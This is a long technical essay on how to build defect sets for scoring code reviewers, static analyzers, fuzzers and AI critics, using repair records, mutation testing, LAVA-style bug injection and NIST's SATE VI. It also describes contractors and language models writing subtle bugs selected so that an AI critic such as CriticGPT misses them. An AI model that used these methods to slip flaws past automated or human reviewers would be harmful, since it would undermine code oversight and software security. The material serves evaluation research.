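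Scores can rise this way without the assessor getting better. If a missed ticket describes the unsafe YAML loading, a new instruction to check how the program loads YAML would probably recover that defect, but it would not help with the next unfamiliar one. The researchers stopped after one round because more rounds would fit the prompt more closely to these tickets.

Any inflation from tuning is small here. With the tuned prompt, GPT-5.5 found two more defects out of 40 on one task and three more out of 49 on the other, which is within the normal variation between runs, and Sonnet 4.6 found one fewer on each. Still, the 57% reported for GPT-5.5 in the study's abstract comes from the tuned prompt, so the 52.5% from before tuning is the safer estimate.

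Newer models may do much better at this kind of review. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found 73.8% of the known vulnerabilities in 260 review tasks, and 81.5% when it ran inside Anthropic's review software. These tasks differ from the earlier ones, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

### Defects that nobody found

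A repair record contains only defects that somebody found. At Airbnb, authorization problems were heavily over-represented, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute to how their three sources discover defects. They sampled authorization and other defects separately, but this cannot add kinds of defects missing from all three sources.

In a made-up example, a program has 100 defects, of which 60 are visible within one file and 40 arise from the way several services interact. Past reviewers found 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so the repair record has 54 + 4 = 58 defects. Assessor A has the same strengths as the reviewers. Assessor B finds 60% of each kind.

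| Assessor | Found among the 58 recorded defects | Found among the 42 unrecorded defects | Found among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, like past reviewers | 49 (84%) | 9 (21%) | 58 |
| B, equally good at both kinds | 35 (60%) | 25 (60%) | 60 |

A scores much higher than B on the recorded defects, but B finds slightly more defects overall and almost three times as many of those that the reviewers missed. A company that already has good reviewers should probably choose B. The example favors A because it assumes that A and the reviewers miss different single-file defects. If they miss the same ones, A adds even less to what the reviewers find.

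Repair records can miss a large share of a project's bugs. *PROBE* (2026) lists 2,457 bugs present in snapshots of 20 software projects and uses the rate of repairs to estimate how many more the maintainers will eventually fix. The known bugs make up 26% to 47% of the estimated total, depending on the model and on whether the count stops after five years or ten. That total excludes bugs that nobody will ever fix.

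Building the test set narrows the selection further and favors defects with a simple history. Of the 404,454 CVE records that Ouchebara and Dupont downloaded, only 30,773 linked to a fixing commit they could use. The Linux kernel supplies 75% of their vulnerable C and C++ functions. Defects4J requires a fix in a single commit, and the first Airbnb task excludes defects that took several pull requests to create.

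A tester can reduce the bias by choosing defects that earlier reviewers missed. One way is to run the assessor on an old release and score it on defects found only years later. Another is to score defects reported by the company's engineers separately from those reported by outsiders, since an assessor that finds most of the first group but few of the second is probably repeating the engineers' work. Both methods need far more than 40 cases, and if the record has too few defects of some kind, the tester has to create more.

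## Seeding small code changes by mutation

Mutation is the easiest way to create defects in large numbers. A tool makes the mutants by applying fixed rules to a working program, so nobody has to invent the defects, and the tool records where each one is. Engineers developed the method to score sets of tests, so most of the evidence about mutants concerns tests, and only some of it applies to reviewers and analyzers.

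### How to compute a mutation score

1. Choose the mutation operators, which are the rules for changing code. Google's system has five, according to Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* It replaces an arithmetic operator, a comparison or a logical connector, inserts a unary operator such as a minus sign, or removes a block of statements.
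2. Apply each operator wherever it fits, making one change per copy.
3. Run the tests on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. To score a reviewer or analyzer, hand over the mutant and check whether any report identifies the change.
4. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input.
5. Divide:

Mutation score = detected mutants / non-equivalent mutants

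Here is a five-line Python function that returns the largest number in a list of integers:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best: best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a tool makes five mutants, and the programmer has one test, which checks that the list [3, 7, 5] gives 7. The programmer later adds a second test, which checks that [4] gives 4.

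| Change | Result for [3, 7, 5] | Result for [4] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ">" becomes "<" | 3 | 4 | First test kills it |
| "best = n" removed | 3 | 4 | First test kills it |
| "return best" becomes "return -best" | -7 | -4 | Either test kills it |
| "numbers[0]" becomes "numbers[1]" | 7 | crash | Only the second test kills it |
| ">" becomes ">=" | 7 | 4 | Equivalent |

The last mutant differs from the original only when n equals best, and then it replaces best with the value it already has, so no test can detect the change. The first test therefore kills three of the four non-equivalent mutants, a score of 75%, and the second test raises the score to 100%. Surviving mutants are useful to programmers because they can reveal untested cases, as the fourth mutant did here.

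No algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 10% to 23% of mutants are equivalent. If a tester leaves them in, a perfect set of tests will score only 77% to 90%. A tester can treat a mutant as equivalent when no test in a large pool kills it, but this also discards mutants that are very hard to detect, which makes the score too high.

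### The two assumptions

The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code. It implies that a real fault, like a mutant, is a small edit away from the correct version. The hypothesis would be false if most real faults took large edits to repair, or edits in several places at once. Some data suggest that they do. In a sample of 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google, the median fix touched 3 files and 46.5 lines. Fixes contain many unrelated changes, as the work on tangled commits showed, but even if only a quarter of those lines repaired the bug, that would be about a dozen lines.

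The other premise, called the coupling effect, is that tests which expose the simple faults will also expose most of the complex ones. If it is true, mutants can be useful even though real faults are often more complicated. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) describes a way to check it with real faults. A researcher takes the tests that missed a fault and adds one that reveals it. If the new test also kills a mutant that the other tests left alive, the fault is coupled to that mutant. The hypothesis is about what usually happens, so one uncoupled fault does not refute it. It would fail if tests that killed every non-equivalent mutant still missed a large share of real faults.

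### Whether mutants can stand in for real faults

The early evidence came from a single C program called space, which has about 5,000 lines and 38 real faults. Andrews and colleagues (2005) found that tests detected mutants and real faults at similar rates, while faults seeded by hand were much harder to detect. Namin and Kakarla (2011) used the same program and faults, and concluded that the relationship between detecting mutants and detecting real faults was weak.

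*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used a much larger sample, the 357 faults in the first version of Defects4J. Tests that killed more mutants also detected more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code the tests ran. Of the 357 faults, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant.

The Google study reports a similar share from an experiment on the 1,502 real bugs, with almost 400,000 mutants in the lines that the fixes changed. For 1,043 bugs (about 70%), at least one mutant survived the tests that existed before the fix and died once the programmer had added tests for the bug. The study's main data set is separate and has 14,730,562 mutants, which the company's system generated over six years and used to show programmers gaps in their tests. As programmers saw more mutants in a file, they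 wrote more tests for it, and fewer new mutants survived.

That is good support for the coupling effect, although the test was lenient, because each bug had roughly 260 mutants, all close to the repair, and one match was enough. Petrović and colleagues also examined 50 of the uncoupled bugs by hand. Stronger versions of the existing operators could have produced a coupled mutant for 14 of them, and new operators, such as swapping one variable name for another, could have done so for another 13. They found no obvious operator for the remaining 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in high-level specifications. If the sample is typical, rule-made changes could not produce a coupled mutant for about one in seven of all the high-priority bugs.

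Few mutants behave like a known real fault, even though most real faults have some mutant that behaves like them. In *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants*, Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2018) studied 1,692 faults and found that only 2% of the killable mutants led to tests that revealed the real fault. A score that counts all mutants equally can therefore be higher for an assessor that misses the mutants resembling real faults. Suppose there are 20 such mutants among 1,000. An assessor that finds all 20 and half of the others scores 51%, while one that finds none of the 20 and 60% of the others scores 59%.

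Many mutants are also redundant, because any test that kills one will kill another. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) used mutants and the 357 Defects4J faults to compare eight methods of ordering tests so that they find faults sooner. Mutants overstated the methods' performance by about 20% on average. After the researchers removed the redundant and trivially easy mutants, the rest understated it by about 3%. The method that did best on mutants was not always the best on real faults, so a buyer who uses mutants to choose between assessors could also fail to pick the one that does best on real faults.

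Nearly all of this evidence comes from code that people wrote, so the 70% figure may not hold for a model's code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated traditional test criteria primarily on developer-written programs.

### The dispute over test-suite size

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) argued that the earlier correlations between mutation score and fault detection were largely an effect of test suite size. A suite with more tests kills more mutants and also finds more faults, so the two would rise together even if killing mutants had nothing to do with finding faults. The study took 231 Java faults and 68 C faults and drew 10,000 random suites for each. When the suites varied in size, most of the correlations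 were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to about 0.05 to 0.20.

The suites with the highest mutation scores still found more faults than random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top 10% of suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect a Java fault and 46 points more likely to detect a C fault. For 40% of the Java faults, the top suites showed no significant improvement. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that mutants are a helpful guide for improving tests but a poor substitute for real faults in experiments.

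Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied that the drop is partly a statistical artifact. A suite either detects a given fault or does not, and a yes-or-no result cannot correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If the scores follow a normal curve, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

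where p is the share of suites that detect the fault, z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area above it, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. The limit is about 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

Fixing the size of the test suites pushes p, the share of suites that detect the fault, toward 0 or 1. For Closure-100, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect the fault. A random tenth of the pool has about a 9% chance (0.9^23) of leaving out all 23. So about 91% of the suites detect the fault, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56 however good the mutants are. The table shows the observed correlations for four faults.

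| Fault | Tests that detect it | Suites with 5% of the pool | Suites with 20% of the pool | Suites of random size, up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Nearly every fixed-size suite detects Chart-24, so detection barely varies and can't be meaningfully correlated with mutation score. For Lang-51, the correlation is higher when suite size is fixed, whereas it would be lower if suite size explained it.

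Chen and colleagues also object to holding the number of tests constant. They argue that the number results from programmers writing tests to check behavior, so fixing it may remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. In their comparison, they added tests one at a time and matched each suite with a random one of the same size. Choosing tests to kill mutants worked better than choosing at random, and the best approach was to cover all the code first and then add tests to kill the surviving mutants.

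Later work on tests written by language models agrees with them about suite size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, analyzed 101,123 tests from 11 models and found little evidence that suite size drives the correlations. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores (r = −0.31), perhaps because the models write more tests for complicated code.

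The reply seems right that the correlations are too sensitive to the number of fault-detecting tests in the pool to settle the matter. But it does not remove the problem Papadakis's team found when they compared mutants with faults directly, by checking which tests detected each. Only about 1% of the mutants had a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When the assessor is a reviewer or analyzer

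A mutant counts as wrong because it behaves differently from the original program, and tests can detect the difference because they come with expected results. A reviewer who sees only the mutant has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders over $50, and a mutant changes "total > 50" to "total >= 50". A test with an order of exactly $50 detects the change, but to a reviewer the mutated line looks like a sensible rule. If the reviewer reports nothing, the tester cannot know whether the reviewer overlooked the line or read it and correctly found no fault.

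Görz and colleagues made 141,278 mutations in seven programs to test fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes or hangs. The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached 30.9% of the mutations and detected only 8.8%. The researchers examined undetected mutations by hand and found that most would still change the program's behavior, but few would make it crash. A fuzzer can't detect a wrong result that causes no crash or hang, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it searched badly.

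An assessor can also go wrong by working out the intended behavior from the faulty code. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an example from an air traffic control simulator. One mutant lowers an aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which makes its holding pattern, the loop it flies while waiting, 24% narrower. The test allows only a 6% error but still passes, because it calculates the expected width from the same wrong speed. This evidence comes from one author and one system, but an AI reviewer that infers a function's purpose from its body could easily make the same mistake. Tests that a model writes from buggy code carry the same risk. Zhao and colleagues point out that mutation scores cannot expose this problem, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the code as given, which excludes any test that reveals the existing bug.

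A reviewer who notices a reversed comparison has shown only that they can notice that kind of fault, and the coupling effect gives little reason to expect them to notice complex ones. The effect can hold for tests because a test that kills a simple mutant has run the code and checked its result, so it may also catch a complex fault in the same place.

Mutants can still be useful if the tester keeps only those that contradict something the assessor can see, such as a written requirement, a comment or the way other code calls the function. In the shipping example, the tester would include the rule "over $50" with the code. A person with the same material should be able to explain what is wrong with each mutant. The assessor should also review the original, as with any faulty and repaired pair.

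### Mutants in deep learning

A neural network gets its behavior from training, so a tool can make mutants either by changing the training data or script and training a new model, or by altering a trained model, for instance by shuffling some of its weights. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski compared both kinds of mutant with 86 real faults from four public collections.

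Training involves chance, so they trained each model five times. For each test input, they calculated the share of runs in which the correct model classified it properly and the faulty model or mutant did not. They then used two measures:

- Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's errors, weighted by how often they occur, that the real fault also causes.
- Behavioral similarity is the overlap between the two sets of errors divided by everything that either of them gets wrong.

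Most of the operators that act before training had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. The best operator that acts after training reached about 0.5. Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling strength, or tied for it, for 56 of the 86 faults.

Median similarity was low for both kinds of operator, ranging from about 0.15 to 0.25 for those that act before training and staying below 0.20 for the others. A mutant with a coupling strength of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.20 causes fewer than half as many errors as the real fault. One likely reason is that the tools discard mutants that do too much damage, while real faults can be of any severity.

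The more realistic mutants also take longer to make, because each one requires a new round of training. An earlier comparison found that altering a trained model is about 150 times faster. However, mutants made this way are useless for testing an assessor that reads code, since they leave the training script and data unchanged.

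## Injecting bugs into working programs

Bug injection adds a complete defect to a working program, ideally along with an input that triggers it. Running the program on that input makes it misbehave, which proves that the bug is real, whereas mutation does not provide this proof. An injector can also supply new bugs for every test. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) describes a plan to give toolmakers newly seeded programs on demand and grade their results automatically.

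### What a good injected bug needs

Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA*, set five requirements. Injected bugs should:

- be cheap and plentiful
- occur throughout the program's execution
- sit within realistic control flow (the order in which code runs) and data flow (the route that values take through it)
- come with a trigger input
- show themselves on only a very small fraction of inputs.

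For SATE VI, Delaitre and colleagues used a similar list, along with the requirement of a human coding style.

The last of the five, that bugs should trigger rarely, is disputed. Rare triggers seem realistic because developers would soon notice a bug that crashes most runs. But Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation*, argue that this matters mainly for fuzzers, which have to run the program, and not for static analyzers. They note that the faulty code in Heartbleed, a famous vulnerability in encryption software, runs on most inputs. They also want the injector to work independently of the techniques under test, because otherwise the injected bugs will leave out whatever neither the injector nor the assessor can detect.

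### How the main injectors work

STONESOUP, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, produced 7,770 test cases by adding small pieces of faulty code to 16 open-source programs. Each case came with some inputs that triggered the fault and some that did not. But the added code had no connection to the host program's data or control flow, so an assessor could analyze it almost as if it stood alone.

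*EvilCoder* (2020) makes existing code unsafe instead of adding new code. It finds a risky operation, such as copying memory, traces a route to it from data a user controls, and then weakens or removes the security checks along the way. The result resembles a mistake a programmer might make. But EvilCoder produces no inputs that trigger the bugs, so it can't rule out that another check still protects the operation. It also finds the routes by static analysis, which makes it a poor source of bugs for testing static analyzers.

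LAVA runs the program and tracks what happens to its input. In an example from Dolan-Gavitt et al., a function reads three numbers, a, b and n, from a file and later copies memory with `memcpy(d, s, n+c)`, where d is the destination.

1. LAVA tracks each byte of a sample file through the program and looks for values that the program has hardly altered and does not use to choose between branches. Here a decides whether the function stops early and n sets the length of a loop, but b decides nothing.
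2. It finds a later operation that such a value could make unsafe. The memcpy call qualifies, because a wrong destination would make it write outside the intended memory.
3. It changes the call to `memcpy(d+(b==0x6c617661)*b, s, n+c)`. The comparison counts as 0 when it is false, so the destination normally stays the same. If b equals that one number, the destination moves by about 1.8 billion bytes.
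4. It compiles the program, writes the number into the sample file and checks for a crash.

The last step rules out many candidate bugs. When the team tested 2,000 candidates in each of four programs, the share that caused a memory error ranged from 9.6% in bash to 53.2% in readelf. Without the check, most of the bugs listed in the answer key for bash would have been wrong entries.

If the chosen value is not available where LAVA needs it, the tool adds two helper functions, lava_set and lava_get, to carry it there. Programmers rarely move data this way, and the functions' names reveal the bug, much as Juliet's labels do.

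Bug-Injector, a tool from the company GrammaTech, inserts bugs from templates, such as a memcpy call with an invalid (null) destination. The tool runs the program's tests and records the variables' values at each statement. For this template, it then searches for a place where one variable is null and another holds a number above 1. It found such a place in the text-search program grep and inserted `memcpy(lastout + 0, prog, out_byte)`. The null value comes from grep's own code, so an analyzer has to follow grep's data flow to find the bug. The test that reached this place serves as the input that triggers the bug.

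The inserted line does nothing useful for grep, which might make a human reviewer suspicious. A tester would also need to delete the comment "POTENTIAL FLAW", which appears just above the line in the printed example.

### How one bug can hide another

Suppose a program crashes on any packet longer than 100 bytes, and a tester adds a second bug, later in the program, that needs a packet longer than 200 bytes. Every packet that could trigger the second bug crashes the program before it reaches that bug. Delaitre's team call this bug shadowing. It also affects static analyzers, which may stop following a path after the first bug because the program's state is no longer defined. An assessor can therefore miss the second bug even if it could detect that bug with the first one removed.

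To prevent shadowing, NIST placed bugs in rarely called functions and avoided other functions that the same inputs reached. After adding each bug, the team reran the inputs that triggered the earlier bugs. Bug-Injector normally avoids shadowing by putting each bug in a separate copy of the program, but the assessor then has to examine many copies. LAVA's developers had to use a single, very simple bug type when they put many bugs in one program, because more varied bugs interfered with each other.

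### Scoring fuzzers with LAVA bugs

In a first experiment, Dolan-Gavitt's team put each of 69 bugs into its own copy of the program `file` and ran a fuzzer on each copy for five hours. The fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs that needed one exact four-byte value to trigger them, but it found 11 of the 14 that any of about two million values would trigger. The score therefore depended heavily on how rare the team had made the triggers.

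Researchers more often used LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix programs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) notes that three of them have a few dozen bugs each, while the fourth, `who`, has more than 2,000. A score pooled over all four therefore mostly measures performance on `who`. NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* announced that many popular bug finders found only 2% of LAVA's bugs. By 2018, relatively simple techniques could find every bug in LAVA-M.

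One such technique relies on the compiled program containing the number that triggers a LAVA bug. A user can extract all such constants and give them to the fuzzer as a "dictionary" of values to try. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran the fuzzer AFL on later programs, most of which had LAVA bugs. AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. The dictionary greatly improved the test result, but real bugs seldom depend on a single number copied straight from the input.

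Newer versions of LAVA use triggers that combine three input values, such as xy − z = C. Some fuzzers still got around this by setting x and y to zero, which leaves only z to solve for.

Bundt's team also looked for real bugs. The programs contained at least 50 that users had already reported, and eight fuzzers found none of them in about 733,000 hours of processor time. This result exaggerates how much harder real bugs are to find than injected ones. Most of the real bugs need a memory checker to make them visible, and the team had left it off because LAVA bugs crash programs even without one. The known bugs in the network tool tcpdump also needed command-line options that the experiments did not use.

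The location of the bugs is better evidence. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two real bugs in `file`, which could be detected without the memory checker, were at least two functions away from such code. In a later experiment, two of the improved fuzzers occasionally found real bugs in `file`, and together they found three of the four.

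LAVA puts its bugs near easily reached code because it needs a recorded run to prove that they trigger. An injector that chose locations at random would spread the bugs more evenly but often could not show that they were real. Bug-Injector has the same limitation, though it matters less for static analyzers, which look for bugs without running the program. Görz and colleagues cite further evidence that LAVA's bugs are unrealistic, including an analysis that found they were not coupled to reported vulnerabilities.

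### Existing and injected bugs in Wireshark

SATE VI is the best direct test of whether injected bugs can stand in for real ones when the assessors are static analyzers. NIST started with 49 bugs from Wireshark's bug tracker. It then wrote a tool to search the code for suitable places to add more, such as loops that free memory, and used the results to inject 26 bugs. Eight were uses of uninitialized pointers, nine were wrong pointer offsets, and nine imitated real Wireshark bugs.

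Analysts recorded the steps that led to each bug and credited a tool if it reported a relevant problem at one of the key steps. The eleven tools were identified by code letters. Three found none of the 75 bugs, and the table shows the results for the other eight.

| Tool | Recall, existing bugs | Recall, injected bugs | Discrimination, existing bugs | Discrimination, injected bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
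| C | 18% | 31% | 14% | 31% |
| B | 16% | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| K | 10% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 31% | 4% | 19% |
| E | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| H | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| F | 2% | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| G | 0% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Average | 9% | 29% | 6% | 27% |

No tool had higher recall on the existing bugs than on the injected ones, and the two sets ranked the tools differently. Tool F found 11 of the 26 injected bugs, more than any other tool, but only 1 of the 49 existing ones. Tool C did best on the existing bugs. The rank correlation between recall on the two sets is about −0.57, so tools that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With only eight tools that could be chance, but it gives a buyer no reason to trust a ranking based on the injected bugs.

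The gap also varied by type of bug. No tool found any of the four injected calculation errors, while five tools found at least one of the eight existing ones. But most tools found several of the seven injected initialization errors and none of the four existing ones.

### Why the results differed

NIST's analysts rated how hard each bug was for a static analyzer. They usually rated a bug within one function as low complexity, and rated bugs that an analyzer could not decide as "extreme". The last column is the average recall of the eight tools on all bugs of that complexity, calculated from the published figures.

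| Complexity | Existing bugs | Injected bugs | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 29 | 4 | 9% |
| High | 12 | 2 | 6% |
| Extreme | 2 | 10 | 1% |

Most existing bugs were of medium or high complexity, while most injected ones were easy or nearly impossible. Delaitre's team partly attributes the gap to the low complexity of many injected bugs.

Differences in complexity probably explain less than half of the gap in recall between existing and injected bugs. If complexity were all that mattered, the recall rates in the table would average about 13% on the existing bugs and 21% on the injected ones, compared with the actual 9% and 29%. The published totals also imply that Tool F found all ten of the low-complexity injected bugs but only one of the six low-complexity existing bugs, and that Tool G found eight of the ten and none of the six.

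Selection may explain part of the remaining gap. The existing bugs had survived until release, while nobody had filtered out the injected bugs that developers would have caught early. The complexity ratings are also partly subjective, and two bugs with the same rating can differ in ways that affect a particular tool's results.

The nine pointer offsets had the opposite effect. One of them changed code that compares four bytes of a packet with the letters "YPNS". The original code passes the address of those bytes, and the faulty version adds ten times the packet's length to that address, so the program reads from the wrong place. The bug is real, but Wireshark's memory management is so complicated that a static analyzer can hardly tell a valid address from an invalid one.

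Almost no tool could find these bugs, which lowered the average recall on the injected set from about 45% to 29%. The other injected bugs were therefore even easier to find than the overall figure suggests. A person or a language model might well notice the odd multiplication by ten, so a bug that is nearly impossible for one kind of assessor to find could be obvious to another.

### SQLite, Sakai and DSpace

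NIST used Bug-Injector to put 30 bugs into the database engine SQLite. The bugs came from only five patterns, and many depended on the variable Sqlite3PendingByte, which the program sets once and no attacker can change. Bug-Injector looks for variables with suitable values, so it can choose a variable whose value is fixed as easily as one whose value comes from the input.

This caused several problems. Ten bugs that were supposed to end in a buffer overflow instead made the program try to allocate zero bytes of memory, which could cause a different error. In 14 of the repaired versions, the dangerous operation could never run, so a tool could ignore it without analyzing the repair. Four other bugs ended at the same line, and when a tool reported only that line, NIST could not tell which bug it had found.

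Tool K found 26 of the 30 bugs but also flagged 23 of their repaired versions, so its discrimination rate was 10%. Tool F, which did best on the injected bugs in Wireshark, found none of the 30. Delaitre and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the SQLite results.

The 30 bugs in Sakai, a Java program for managing online courses, were all SQL injections, which let an attacker insert commands into a database query. NIST made them by building the query directly from user input and sending it through a method called createStatement. The safe version used prepareStatement, which keeps the input separate from the command. An analyzer could tell the versions apart by the method name alone. Four of the six tools that looked for SQL injections had a discrimination rate equal to their recall, but they could have achieved this without tracing how the input reached the query. A safe version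 that kept createStatement and filtered the input would have been a better test.

In DSpace, a Java program for running online archives, NIST compared how well tools found 18 existing and 12 injected cross-site scripting bugs, which let an attacker run code in another user's browser. Most tools had fairly similar recall on both sets. Tool O, for example, found 83% of the existing bugs and 92% of the injected ones. The exception was Tool N, which found 22% and 75%. The difference in recall was smaller than in Wireshark, perhaps because even the existing bugs were fairly simple, though only a third of them were of low complexity, compared with all the injected ones. Results from one program and bug type should therefore not be applied to another.

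### Checks to make before the test

Most of these problems were detectable before any toolmaker received the programs.

1. Compare the injected bugs with known real ones by type and complexity. In Wireshark, 20 of the 26 injected bugs had low or extreme complexity, compared with 8 of the 49 existing bugs.
2. Trace the values that cause each bug back to the program's input, then change the input and confirm that the values change. The SQLite variable would have failed this check.
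3. Run the trigger input with a memory checker and compare the type and place of the failure with the answer key. This would have caught the zero-sized blocks of memory and the four bugs that shared a line. Repeat the run for every earlier bug after adding a new one, in case one hides another.
4. Check that some input reaches the repaired code, and that the trigger input no longer causes a failure. The 14 repairs that disabled code in SQLite would have failed the first part.
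5. Score a simple text search on the pairs. A search that flagged every use of createStatement could have told the faulty Sakai code from the repaired code, which shows that the pairs were too easy to separate.
6. Have an expert in the kind of assessor under test decide whether it could tell the faulty version from the repaired one. This would have excluded the nine pointer offsets from a test of static analyzers.
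7. Run a few assessors on both real and injected bugs, and compare their recall and ranking. NIST made this comparison after the exposition, when it was too late to replace the bugs.

The trial run needs enough real bugs to reveal any difference between them and the injected ones, because even a moderate difference would distort an estimate of how many defects remain in a program. NIST could not have done a trial run for SQLite or Sakai, because it had no existing bugs in those programs to compare with the injected ones.

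## Faults written by people and by language models

An injection tool can add only the faults that its rules or templates describe. A person can read a program, work out what it is for and write a mistake that suits it, but this is slow and expensive. Language models can do the same job in bulk, and researchers now use them to write faults as well as to find them.

### Bugs hidden from an AI critic

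In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code and comment on its problems. This took a large supply of code with known bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how contractors produced it:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written for a user and edited it to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. This description became the answer key.
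3. The contractor ran an AI critic on the edited code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.
4. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the edited code.

Contractors ranked critiques more reliably when the code had a known bug. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unedited code also did much worse.

The rule in step 3 lets through many bugs that the critic often finds. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each try, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes in 88% of cases, and one that it finds 90% of the time still passes in 27%. Contractors also did not always follow the rule, but McAleese's team found that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

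ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though contractors had looked for bugs that a model would miss. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The team also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT itself had made and that a contractor had pointed out during ordinary rating work. On these bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. They compared whole critiques, so this figure does not measure the share of bugs found.

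The inserted bugs were more severe than the found ones and harder for people to spot. This is partly because a person had already caught every found bug. Repair records have the same bias. Neither set represents the errors that nobody noticed.

Two smaller experiments came closer to those errors. In one, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly low. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first.

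The other experiment used hard competition problems, where a test suite could show which of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to choose between them. An early critic did not significantly help them. A high score on inserted bugs therefore did not carry over to a model's own errors on difficult problems.

Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. OpenAI normally improved its critiques by searching through 28 candidates for each piece of code. Without this search, CriticGPT was well ahead of ordinary ChatGPT on the inserted bugs but could be less comprehensive on the found ones. ChatGPT had more training, and a version with similar training to CriticGPT's did worse than CriticGPT on the found bugs too. But a tester who used only inserted bugs would have overestimated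 CriticGPT's lead over the ChatGPT that people were using.

To check that the edits left no obvious traces, the team trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly, which rules out the crudest giveaways, such as a telltale comment. Larger models did steadily better, but they may have detected the bugs themselves, so their success doesn't show that the bugs are unrealistic.

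CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not open other files, so it is a poor guide to the assessors of 2026. Training methods have also changed. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human supervision by rewarding feedback that helped another model correct its code. McAleese's team had also suggested training models to insert the bugs, and several groups have since done so.

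### How a model writes a fault

The simplest method is to give a model working code and ask for a bug, but the results are often poor. DebugBench, an early collection, used GPT-4 to insert bugs into solutions to programming exercises. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) found that 832 of DebugBench's 1,414 faulty Python programs could not be parsed, so any Python interpreter would reject them. Some of the bugs came with the comment "Here is the bug". *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that plain prompting led to superficial one-line bugs.

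Szalontai and colleagues instead trained a model on 10,310 pairs of human-written programs, each containing a wrong and a correct solution by the same person to the same exercise. The model learned to write a diff, which marks the lines to add and remove, because models asked for the whole faulty program often returned the original program unchanged. The team then generated ten candidate faulty versions of each of 3,438 programs and discarded those that did not parse, duplicated another, passed every test or changed too much of the program. This left 12,629 faulty programs, about 37% of the candidates, with a median length of ten lines.

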